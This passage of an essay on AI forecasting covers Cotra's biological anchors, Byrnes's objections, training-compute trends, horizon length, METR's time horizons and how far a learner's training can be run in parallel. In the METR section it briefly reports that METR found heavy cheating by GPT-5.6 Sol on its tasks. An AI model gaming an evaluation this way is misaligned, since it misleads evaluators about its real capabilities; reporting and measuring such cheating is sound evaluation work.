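Byrnes also objects that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second already translates the work of neurons into the work of a computer, and the price of computing already reflects how well people make chips. Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. He reckons that a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would draw 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Someone who multiplied this by another 1,000, because human technology is generally less efficient than nature, would arrive at 200 megawatts and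 would have charged for the same weakness twice. (His 200 kilowatts is far too high for current chips. One Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. His point does not depend on the figure.)

He would expect a factor well below 1 once engineers had worked on the algorithm for a few years, because a computer doesn't need to imitate every neuron. If 30 neurons exist only to produce a steady rhythm, a programmer can replace them with a single sine function.

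The charge of double counting holds for hardware, but Cotra's factor also covers software. Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain's tasks would take with the right software, which nobody had in 2020. A learning method that gets less out of each operation than the brain does will need more operations, however good the chips are. Byrnes can leave out these extra operations because he assumes someone has found a method as good as the brain's.

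The comparisons with nature have a different weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide almost no evidence of how good machine learning was in 2020.

Byrnes did not reply to the point about inborn knowledge, which is the hardest one for him to answer. His own theory of the brain implies that developers would need the inherited reward signals as well as the learning algorithm. If finding those signals took 1,000 full-length attempts, the search would use 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as Cotra's median before the cuts. Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, after many small experiments. Labs already work this way, but the approach might fail here if a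 poor set of reward signals caused problems only late in the learner's development.

### What later training runs show

Training runs reached the raw figure of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years of the report. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, came close, at about 9 × 10²³. Google's PaLM passed it in April 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens:

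6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest known run is now 200 times bigger than PaLM's. The later figures in this table are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
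| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The training runs of 2026 are harder to place because most labs keep their compute figures secret. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

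"Most" allows for larger exceptions. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov replies that Claude Fable 5.0 may still have taken about 3 × 10²⁶. He guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

All these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, counting experiments. The final run is the fairer comparison with a childhood, since a lab's experiments are more like evolution.

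No model has yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so 10²⁴ FLOP was clearly not enough with deep learning. Cotra never thought it would be. Her adjusted median of 10²⁸ is still 20 times the largest known run, but she meant it for 2020 algorithms, and later ones get more out of each operation. Astral Codex Ten puts the improvement at about threefold a year, much faster than she expected. Over the five years from her report to Grok 4, that multiplies to about 240:

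(5 × 10²⁶) × 240 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency

On this estimate, Grok 4 exceeded even the adjusted anchor by a factor of twelve. The rate of improvement is uncertain, but Grok 4 would have fallen short only if the rate were below about 1.8-fold a year. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor as a forecast for deep learning, but it isn't decisive, because Cotra gave a 50 per cent chance that the requirement would be above the median.

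It is much weaker evidence about the kind of learner Byrnes has in mind, because labs have used compute very differently from the brain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation as Cotra's figure for a lifetime. It has 405 billion parameters, or one for every 250 synapses in the brain, and it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is 78,000 times Dwarkesh's figure for a person. Companies have kept scaling up, but testing whether a machine could grow up as a child does would require far more parameters and far less data.

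Putting the right mixture into an existing algorithm would not help much. The Chinchilla paper's fitted equation gives a loss (lower is better) of about 3.6 for an infinitely large network that reads 200 million tokens once, and about 2.6 for a network of GPT-2's size that reads 10 billion tokens. So a deep learning model the size of the brain, trained on a child's share of text, would probably predict text worse than GPT-2 did in 2019.

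Passing 10²⁴ FLOP does show that the price of computing is no longer an obstacle to a learner as efficient as a person. By Epoch AI's count, about a dozen developers had trained a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Any of them could afford to run such a learner if it knew how to build one, even if the learner needed ten times the compute in Cotra's raw figure. Bigger training runs cannot settle whether anyone will find the algorithm.

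Deep learning could still reach Cotra's milestone without such an algorithm, by continuing to use far more data than a person does. McCandlish's statement suggests that the required compute is falling, since some frontier models now need less than 100 times the raw anchor. Anthropic has not said whether the required data is falling too.

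## Horizon length: how long a learner waits for feedback

Cotra's three neural network hypotheses differ only in the effective horizon length they assume, and their median requirements range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value between one subjective second and several subjective years was plausible. In her framework, claiming that slow feedback will hold AI back means claiming that the effective horizon is long.

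### What the horizon measures

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before a developer can tell, to a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. She measures this data in subjective seconds.

A model that predicts text can check each guess against the next token, so its horizon is a second or less. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay by a researcher at Epoch AI, contrasts balancing a pole on one hand, where feedback also takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The horizon for running a company could be 100 million times as long as the horizon for balancing a pole.

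Cotra lists delay, luck, rare or misleading scores, and uncommon but important situations as things that lengthen a horizon. A hand of poker takes a minute or two, but two players of nearly equal skill may need tens of thousands of hands to find out who is better. A program that learned poker purely from its winnings would therefore have a horizon of weeks. The horizon also depends on how the learner is taught. An apprentice cabinetmaker whose teacher corrects every cut has a horizon of minutes, even if a cabinet takes a month to build.

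### The formula

Cotra estimates training compute as follows:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the arithmetic the model does in each subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that she estimated from existing scaling results. The exponent α sets how quickly the need for data grows with the size of the model.

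F × H is the compute needed to process one data point, a stretch of experience just long enough to judge a change to the model. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. When α is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

The units of H are consistent, because a subjective second is itself an amount of data, but readers have complained that they are unclear. The definition describes an amount of data, Cotra measures H in seconds, and the formula uses seconds per data point.

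A harder complaint is that the formula seems to need the amount of experience it takes for the model to learn as much as one data point should teach, and the definition doesn't supply this. Cotra has to assume that once experience is divided into pieces of length H, a model of a given size needs the same number of pieces whatever it is learning. This assumption is the "horizon length hypothesis" in the title of the Epoch AI essay.

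### Learning a video game as fast as a person

Cotra's worked example is a model that can learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person can. To tell whether a change has made the model a better learner, the developer has to give it a new game and see how well it plays after some practice. Cotra allows one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, for this.

She assumes a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. K is 1,700.

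data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

training compute = 10¹¹ × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(Her report prints 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10²⁶. Her stated answer of 2 × 10²⁵ follows from the 3 billion parameters.)

The model would need 65 billion hours of play, or about 7 million years. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she thought optimistic for 2020, training it would cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had done it, since a model that learns video games quickly isn't worth that much.

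The total is proportional to H, so the same model becomes cheap or impossible depending on how long each lesson lasts.

| Effective horizon length | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million |
| 1 day | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | $5.6 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10²⁹ | $2 trillion |

A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so going from the first row to the last multiplies the training requirement by 30 million. No other input in the example is so uncertain. The later Chinchilla results suggest about 20 data points per parameter, or 60 billion for 3 billion parameters, which is almost exactly Cotra's number. At the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters she assumes for a transformative model, the Chinchilla rule gives about nine times as many data points as her estimate, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty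 about H.

### Why the horizon might be years

Cotra's case for a long horizon is an argument about learning ability:

1. For one model to transform the economy on its own, it would probably have to learn new skills and ideas about as efficiently as a person.
2. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, is far less efficient than that, and researchers are unlikely to write a much better method by hand soon.
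3. So developers would have to use the inefficient method to train a model that has its own, better way of learning. This is meta-learning.
4. Evolution gave people their learning ability by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models is the better learner could take about as much experience.

The first premise comes from her milestone, which a model trained in 2020 would have met only by speeding up growth tenfold within a few years. It could do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing research so quickly that people could not keep up and explain things to it. Either way, it would constantly encounter material it had not seen in training.

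The last premise uses the length of evolution's feedback loop but not evolution's total computation, which is the basis of the separate evolution anchor. Cotra calls generation length a "naive" default and thinks the real horizon could be much shorter.

She also describes what such training might look like. Copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Or the model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person graded the result. With enough hardware, the attempt might take only hours of wall-clock time. But people could then take part in only a tiny share of the training, because they can't be sped up.

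### How a long task can have a short horizon

Cotra gives several reasons why developers might avoid long waits for feedback. The most familiar is that they can replace the distant result with a judgement available now. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions that they expect to have good results later. Children, for example, brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could learn from experience that brushing prevents decay. This works as long as someone already knows which actions lead to good results.

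Another approach is to break the work up. A person deciding whether to sell a company makes a chain of short inferences, each sensible on its own. Developers could train a model on the inferences, run it for many steps to reach a decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and then learning to imitate the result.

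Training on short tasks may also generalise to longer ones. For example, the easiest way for a model to master addition on small numbers may be to learn the real rule, which works on numbers of any length.

Even where long lessons are unavoidable, there may be few of them. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn to control a complicated body, and also to walk left, which brings a reward only after 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard but gives feedback at every step. "Go left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is trivial to store. If a million parameters deal with walking and ten with direction, the average horizon is:

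(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 steps

OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, may be a real example of a short horizon limiting long-term strategy. Cotra puts a typical game at about 20 minutes and the program's horizon at only about two. The program beat people largely through fast combat, and its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

Some valuable work also comes in short episodes, such as a doctor's assessment of a new patient or an investor's study of one company. In other cases, a model may act for only an hour while the consequences take a year to unfold. A simulator can often simulate that year with much less compute than it would take to run the model.

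How much these methods save depends on the mix of lessons that remains. Cotra tried a simple model in which lesson lengths rise in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds (32 years). The average horizon is 15 minutes if 80 per cent of the data goes to the shortest lessons, 80 per cent of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, but 4.4 years if the share at each step is 20 per cent.

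In the favourable case, only about one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these account for more than half of the 15-minute average. To keep the longest data points from dominating the total time, the number of data points has to fall more than tenfold for each tenfold increase in length.

### Testing the hypothesis

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman, 2023) is the best direct test of how the horizon enters the formula. Part of the study varied the horizon in a toy task based on images of handwritten digits, while keeping the images the same. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the scaling law and had little effect on the exponent. This supports the general form of Cotra's equation, in which H multiplies the total and leaves α unchanged. But recognising a digit is the same skill however late the reward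 arrives, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills that only become apparent over months.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds some theoretical support for the hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, a longer horizon adds noise to the estimate of which changes helped, and the learner needs proportionally more samples to average the noise out. The measured scaling exponents support the hypothesis less well because they vary widely between tasks. The essay doesn't treat this variation as a refutation, because exponents are hard to measure. Expert teams got the exponent for language wrong before the Chinchilla study corrected it. The same difficulty leaves forecasters little hope of measuring the horizon of a task like running a company.

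Its main objection is that nobody would train a model on the long task from scratch. Developers pretrain it on something that takes little compute, move to easier versions of the task, and use a small amount of long-horizon data at the end. Using the final task's length in the formula therefore overstates the compute, perhaps enormously. The author suggests estimating the compute for each phase separately but had not tried it, and concludes that the hypothesis can't give usable numbers, while stressing that this conclusion is weak. In the comments, the author leans towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long problems into short ones.

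The argument for multi-year horizons also has weaknesses. Its first premise holds only if transformative AI must learn as fast as people do. Cotra herself thought that short-horizon models could take over at least 5 per cent of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. Byrnes rejects the second premise because he expects people to discover an algorithm that learns like the brain.

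The step from evolution to developers is the weakest. Natural selection took a generation because it could act only on survival and reproduction. A developer can compare how quickly two models learn chemistry by giving both a textbook and testing them a day later. The test might miss qualities that matter over a career, such as knowing when to abandon a project, but it would cover much of what people mean by learning quickly.

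Language models have also developed some ability to learn, even without training on tasks with long waits for feedback. In 2020 Cotra noted that GPT-3 could learn from a few examples in its prompt, but only on tasks that a person would understand from the description and finish within a minute. Current models can do far more, largely because they were trained to predict the next token. But they rarely retain what they learn from a prompt, so they have not shown the months-long learning that Cotra's argument is about.

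### METR's time horizons measure something else

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" that people easily confuse with Cotra's horizon length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured in hours of a human expert's work, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, times them, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

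Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, while METR's describes the difficulty of the tasks the finished model can do. METR's horizon is not the time the agent takes, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, so a model can't reach a long horizon by repetition. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

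In 2025, METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026 they were growing faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. She had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and already thought that was much too low.

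The measurements had also become very imprecise, because the tests were nearly too easy for the models. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result was 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, July 2026).

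On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives new results from a suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

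The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A consistent error in those human times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

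### What success on long tasks implies

In 2025, short-horizon training looked like a good explanation for what AI could not do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than performing each one. AI Futures Project linked this to Cotra's work. It guessed that training was perhaps 90 per cent next-token prediction and 9 per cent simple coding problems and short essays, because these are quick to run and easy to grade. No lab can train a model by having it start a billion companies, and even a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

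If a model could do only tasks as long as its training lessons, horizons should have stopped growing at a few hours or become ruinously expensive to extend. Cotra's formula gives an idea of the expense. Take a model with a trillion active parameters, which does about 10¹³ FLOP in the time a person reads for one second, and suppose that each data point had to be a 40-hour week:

10¹³ × 144,000 × 1,700 × (10¹²)^0.8 ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

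This requirement is 20,000 times the compute used in the largest known training run. Labs don't publish the size of their latest models or the compute used to train them, but no plausible correction would close this gap. Even if the model needed only a tenth as much experience as a person to do the week's work, the requirement would still be 2,000 times the compute of that run. By the same formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for an average horizon of about seven seconds. Either the formula is wrong, or models can do week-long tasks after training in which nearly all the lessons are very short.

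The second explanation fits what Cotra said about combining short steps and needing few long lessons. People seem to manage long projects in the same way. A forty-year-old has lived only forty years, far too few to learn year-long planning by trial and error. AI Futures Project points to Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook one stage at a time, by programming, raising money and hiring, with at most a vague plan for the whole. If long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as keeping notes and choosing the next subgoal, each further increase in task length should require less new learning.

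The longer training tasks labs have added may still matter a great deal. METR thought the faster growth since 2024 could reflect reinforcement learning on whole tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute, because labs can't keep multiplying a share that is already large. On that view, feedback length could become a serious constraint after a period of easy gains.

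METR's tasks also favour AI because most of them involve software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with real work inside the labs. At 80 per cent success, it puts the horizon for that work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

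The November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of them good enough to use, though they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links such results to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

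These two tasks are mainly ill-defined rather than slow to score. An expert can read a philosophical argument and mark it the same afternoon, but there is no cheap way to get a mark that everyone accepts. Under Cotra's definition, an unreliable score lengthens the effective horizon just as a late one does, but the remedies differ. A lab can improve an unreliable score by paying more experts to agree on one. If the score depends on whether a research programme succeeds in five years' time, extra experts can only guess at the result.

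METR's tasks provide the least evidence about learning, the ability that made Cotra expect long horizons. METR designs them so that someone new to a project can complete them without background knowledge, and a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who has been there for a year does the same work faster and avoids mistakes that a newcomer would not notice. A model could finish a week-long task with no experience of the project and still be no better at such tasks after doing fifty in a row.

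## Whether a childhood of learning can be compressed

A machine may be able to gain a year's experience in far less time than the year an employee needs, in which case even a long apprenticeship would cause little delay. Whether it can matters most for the kind of learner Steven Byrnes has in mind, which would learn from about 30 subjective years of experience. The 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train it would be cheap, but the lab would still have to wait while it learned.

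A lab could shorten the learning time by running the learner on faster hardware, so that it gets through an hour of experience in less than an hour. It could also have many copies learn different things at once and then combine what they learned, or put the lessons in a better order, so that the learner wastes less time on material it isn't ready for.

### Running one learner faster

Byrnes starts from AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, which trained for 14 days on about 10²³ FLOP. A childhood needs ten times as much computation, so he supposes it would take ten times as long:

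14 days × 10 = 140 days

30 years ÷ 140 days ≈ 80 subjective seconds per second of wall-clock time

He expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, so he concludes that training could plausibly delay transformative AI by less than five years. Five years is generous, since two consecutive runs at this speed would take about nine months, and they would still fit into five years if the learner ran at only 12 times real time.

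The comparison with AlphaStar is weaker than the arithmetic. Much of AlphaStar's speed came from playing many games at once. Byrnes assumed, as a worst case, that a brain-like learner could follow only one stream of experience. Such a learner would match AlphaStar's pace only if a lab could split the work within each moment among chips as well as it could split separate games. Byrnes says his estimate depends on this.

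He also found a reason to doubt it in a comparison by the research group AI Impacts, which measured how quickly the brain and supercomputers each pass messages around a network. The group estimated that the brain passes 18 to 640 trillion messages a second, which the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite match. By that measure, a simulated childhood would take decades.

Byrnes replies that the benchmark sends messages between random points, so nearly all of them cross from one chip to another, which he assumes is the slow part. But most connections in the brain are short, so if 400 chips shared the work, each handling a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay on one chip. He estimates that this would cut the traffic between chips roughly a thousandfold.

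Neurons are also slow. In one second, a signal can pass through perhaps a hundred of them in a row. A computer running at 80 times real time would have 125 microseconds for each step, and a message between chips in a modern cluster takes only a few microseconds. So that speed looks physically possible, although nobody can test it without the algorithm.

### How long a lab would let a run last

No lab would start a 30-year run, because a rival who began later with better chips would finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computation a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g. Waiting gets the lab better chips but leaves less time to use them. The total computation done by the deadline is proportional to:

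e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. Better hardware alone gives a g of 0.28 and a best length of about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms raises g to 0.82 and shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Including growth in the lab's budget as well raises g to 1.85 and shortens the best length to six and a half months. Epoch AI's later estimate, based on newer trends, is about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

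*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* checked the model against 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within all but the strictest of the limits, but labs did not seem to be choosing run lengths the way the model assumes. On average, the runs used chips that were two and a half years old. New chips also come out only every year or two, so a short delay usually gains nothing. In reply, a researcher at Epoch AI said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the downside of releasing late, and that recent large runs such as Llama 3's took up to 90 days. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold. That seems reasonable, since a lab that worries about releasing late has another reason to keep runs short.

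A learner would have to run at 40 times real time to fit 30 subjective years into nine months. Byrnes's figure is twice that, so his learner would finish in four and a half months. A learner running at only five times real time would take six years, and a lab would probably do better to wait for faster machines.

### Many copies learning at once

In the comments on his article, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which a developer makes ten identical copies of a model with a mind like an eight-year-old's. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Byrnes asked whether the developer could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that was no worse than if it had done the ten things in turn.

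Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that a biologist who might say a childhood of learning can't be compressed, because brains don't learn in parallel, would be assuming the answer. Animals can't split and merge, so they would never have learned in parallel even if their learning algorithm allowed it. Gwern also argued that more data is almost always better than less. Someone about to enter a maze of deadly traps, for example, would be glad to watch as many others as possible go through first.

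Gwern pointed out that AI training already works like this. AlphaZero learned its games in hours by running hundreds or thousands of copies, each playing at an ordinary pace. GPT-3 learned from millions of tokens at a time. Gwern expected a general AI to be able to use even more parallel hardware, because it would have many different tasks to learn, and said the limit would probably be how much hardware was available. Byrnes agreed that copies would help but didn't know whether they would cut 30 subjective years to 15, five or two.

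Part of the answer comes from the mathematics of ordinary training. For each example, the training program calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. This set of changes is called the gradient. Gradients differ between examples, so the program averages them over a batch before updating the model once. Copies of the model can process different parts of the batch at the same time. The average over a small batch depends heavily on which examples happen to be in it. With a large batch, the average is almost the same as it would be for the whole dataset, so adding more examples hardly changes it.

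McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this as a formula:

progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradients of single examples disagree, compared with the size of their average. With a batch a tenth as large as the noise scale, each update makes 9 per cent of the greatest possible progress. This rises to 50 per cent when the batch equals the noise scale and 91 per cent when it is ten times as large. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each update more than five times as useful, while the second less than doubles its value. Training at the turning point, called the critical batch size, takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. A lab can't go below the minimum number of updates by running more copies.

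The critical batch size was tens of thousands of images for a standard photo-recognition task and millions of time steps for Dota 2, which supports Gwern's view that more copies can usefully learn in parallel when a task is complicated. Byrnes's ten copies should learn mostly different things, because trucks, baking and sandcastles have little in common. If all ten had read the same truck book, merging them would add almost nothing.

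His copies also learn for an hour before they merge, whereas standard training merges copies after every batch. Some methods let copies train separately for a while. Min tried two of them, hoping to get the benefits of small batches at the speed of large ones, but neither gave a clear or consistent improvement.

### How many updates a childhood needs

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) later measured the critical batch size for language models directly. Merrill and colleagues took saved versions of a model from different points in its training, continued each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did as well as the smaller ones. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. Copies therefore help least at the very beginning, when the model makes the same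 big mistakes on every page and a few pages are enough to show what to change. Near the end of training, its mistakes are rarer and more varied. By starting with small batches and doubling their size twice, Merrill and colleagues trained a model with 43 per cent fewer updates and a slightly better result. They also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so the 2018 formula is a better guide to the shape of the trade-off than to the numbers.

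Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20 per cent more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of updates. It grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data and hardly depended on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different equation, in which the number of updates needed to reach a given loss barely changes with model size. On these results, a network as large as a brain would not need longer training because of its size alone.

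*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' result in tokens:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

The table applies this to Dwarkesh's figure of 200 million words for a childhood and to a modern dataset of 20 trillion tokens. Its last row shows Min's best result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on little data. The times assume 2.1 seconds per update, Min's optimistic estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model.

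| Training text | Tokens per batch | Updates in a row | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens, read once | 180,000 | 1,100 | 40 minutes |
| 20 trillion tokens, read once | 41 million | 490,000 | 12 days |
| 1 billion tokens, read 32 times | 262,000 | 122,000 | 3 days |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and at the upper end the formula extrapolates far beyond the data. If the critical batch stops growing at 17 million tokens, training on the 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 million updates, which would take a month. *LIBRA* (2026) also stresses that the critical size is not a hard limit. A lab can still save some time with larger batches if it uses more tokens. Real training runs take months mainly because the models are large and each update requires so much arithmetic.

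The table suggests that an ordinary network could read, in under an hour, all the words a person hears and reads by adulthood. It would learn little, because existing methods get far less from each page than a child does. Reading the same text many times helps, but Min's best recipe took nearly 50 times as many updates as one pass over the same billion tokens at the critical batch size. It used small batches because they slow the model's memorisation of its examples. With tuned settings, batches of 64 sequences gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 3.12 for batches of 512.

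Using more chips can even make the result worse. With time for 8,000 updates, Min got the best result from large batches on 64 chips, but with time for 32,000, small batches on 16 chips did better. If a learner that gets as much from its experience as a child does also needs small batches, developers may have to accept slower training to get that efficiency.

### Three thousand updates instead of 117,000

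Gwern's most striking example was an image classifier that learned in 3,000 updates, each using the full dataset, while the usual method took 117,000 updates. Gwern estimated that this could make training 39 times faster with unlimited compute.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The ordinary method went through the photographs 300 times in batches of 128, updating the model after each batch, and classified 95.70 per cent of new photographs correctly. Switching to one update per pass lowered accuracy to 75.42 per cent. Ten times as many passes raised it to 87.36 per cent, and a cap on the size of each update raised it to 93.85 per cent. Adding a penalty that reproduces the effect of small batches raised it to 95.68 per cent, about the same as the ordinary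 method.

The full-dataset version made fewer updates but needed much more computation. It processed 150 million images instead of 15 million, and the penalty added to the computation. Training would be 39 times faster only if an update on 50,000 images took no longer than one on 128. Geiping and colleagues wanted to know why small batches work, and they call their method far less efficient than normal training.

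Still, a lab could easily afford a tenfold increase for a learner that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP. The result also shows that small batches are not essential, because other techniques can replace them. It is unclear whether this carries over to language. Min tried a related idea, adding artificial noise to large batches, and got no reliable benefit.

Copies also help with practice by trial and error. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts at each problem. As they increased the batch from 64 problems to 1,024, the model learned about as much from each attempt, so it needed roughly a sixteenth as many updates with the batch of 1,024 as with the batch of 64. The pattern did not hold at 2,048 problems, and it depended on careful tuning. When the team doubled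 the batch without making each update larger, the model needed 67 per cent more attempts to reach the same score.

More chips can't shorten a very large training run indefinitely, because updates have to follow one another and, within each update, the data has to pass through the network's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that, with the technology of the time, chips in a three-month run above about 10²⁸ FLOP would spend more and more of their time waiting for data, and that a three-month run above 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible. A childhood of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below both limits, but Cotra's requirements for medium and long horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, are far above them. Training those models in three months would have required much bigger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, whatever the budget.

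For ordinary networks, then, copies save far more time than in Byrnes's most hopeful estimate, which cuts 30 years to two. A learner that updated itself after every subjective second of a 30-year childhood would make about a billion updates one after another, compared with about a thousand in the first row of the table. But a brain-like algorithm might depend more on the order in which it learns things. A child often needs the answer to one question before thinking of the next. A thousand copies could each ask a question at the same time, but none of those questions could build on the answers to the others.

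### Whether lessons need an order

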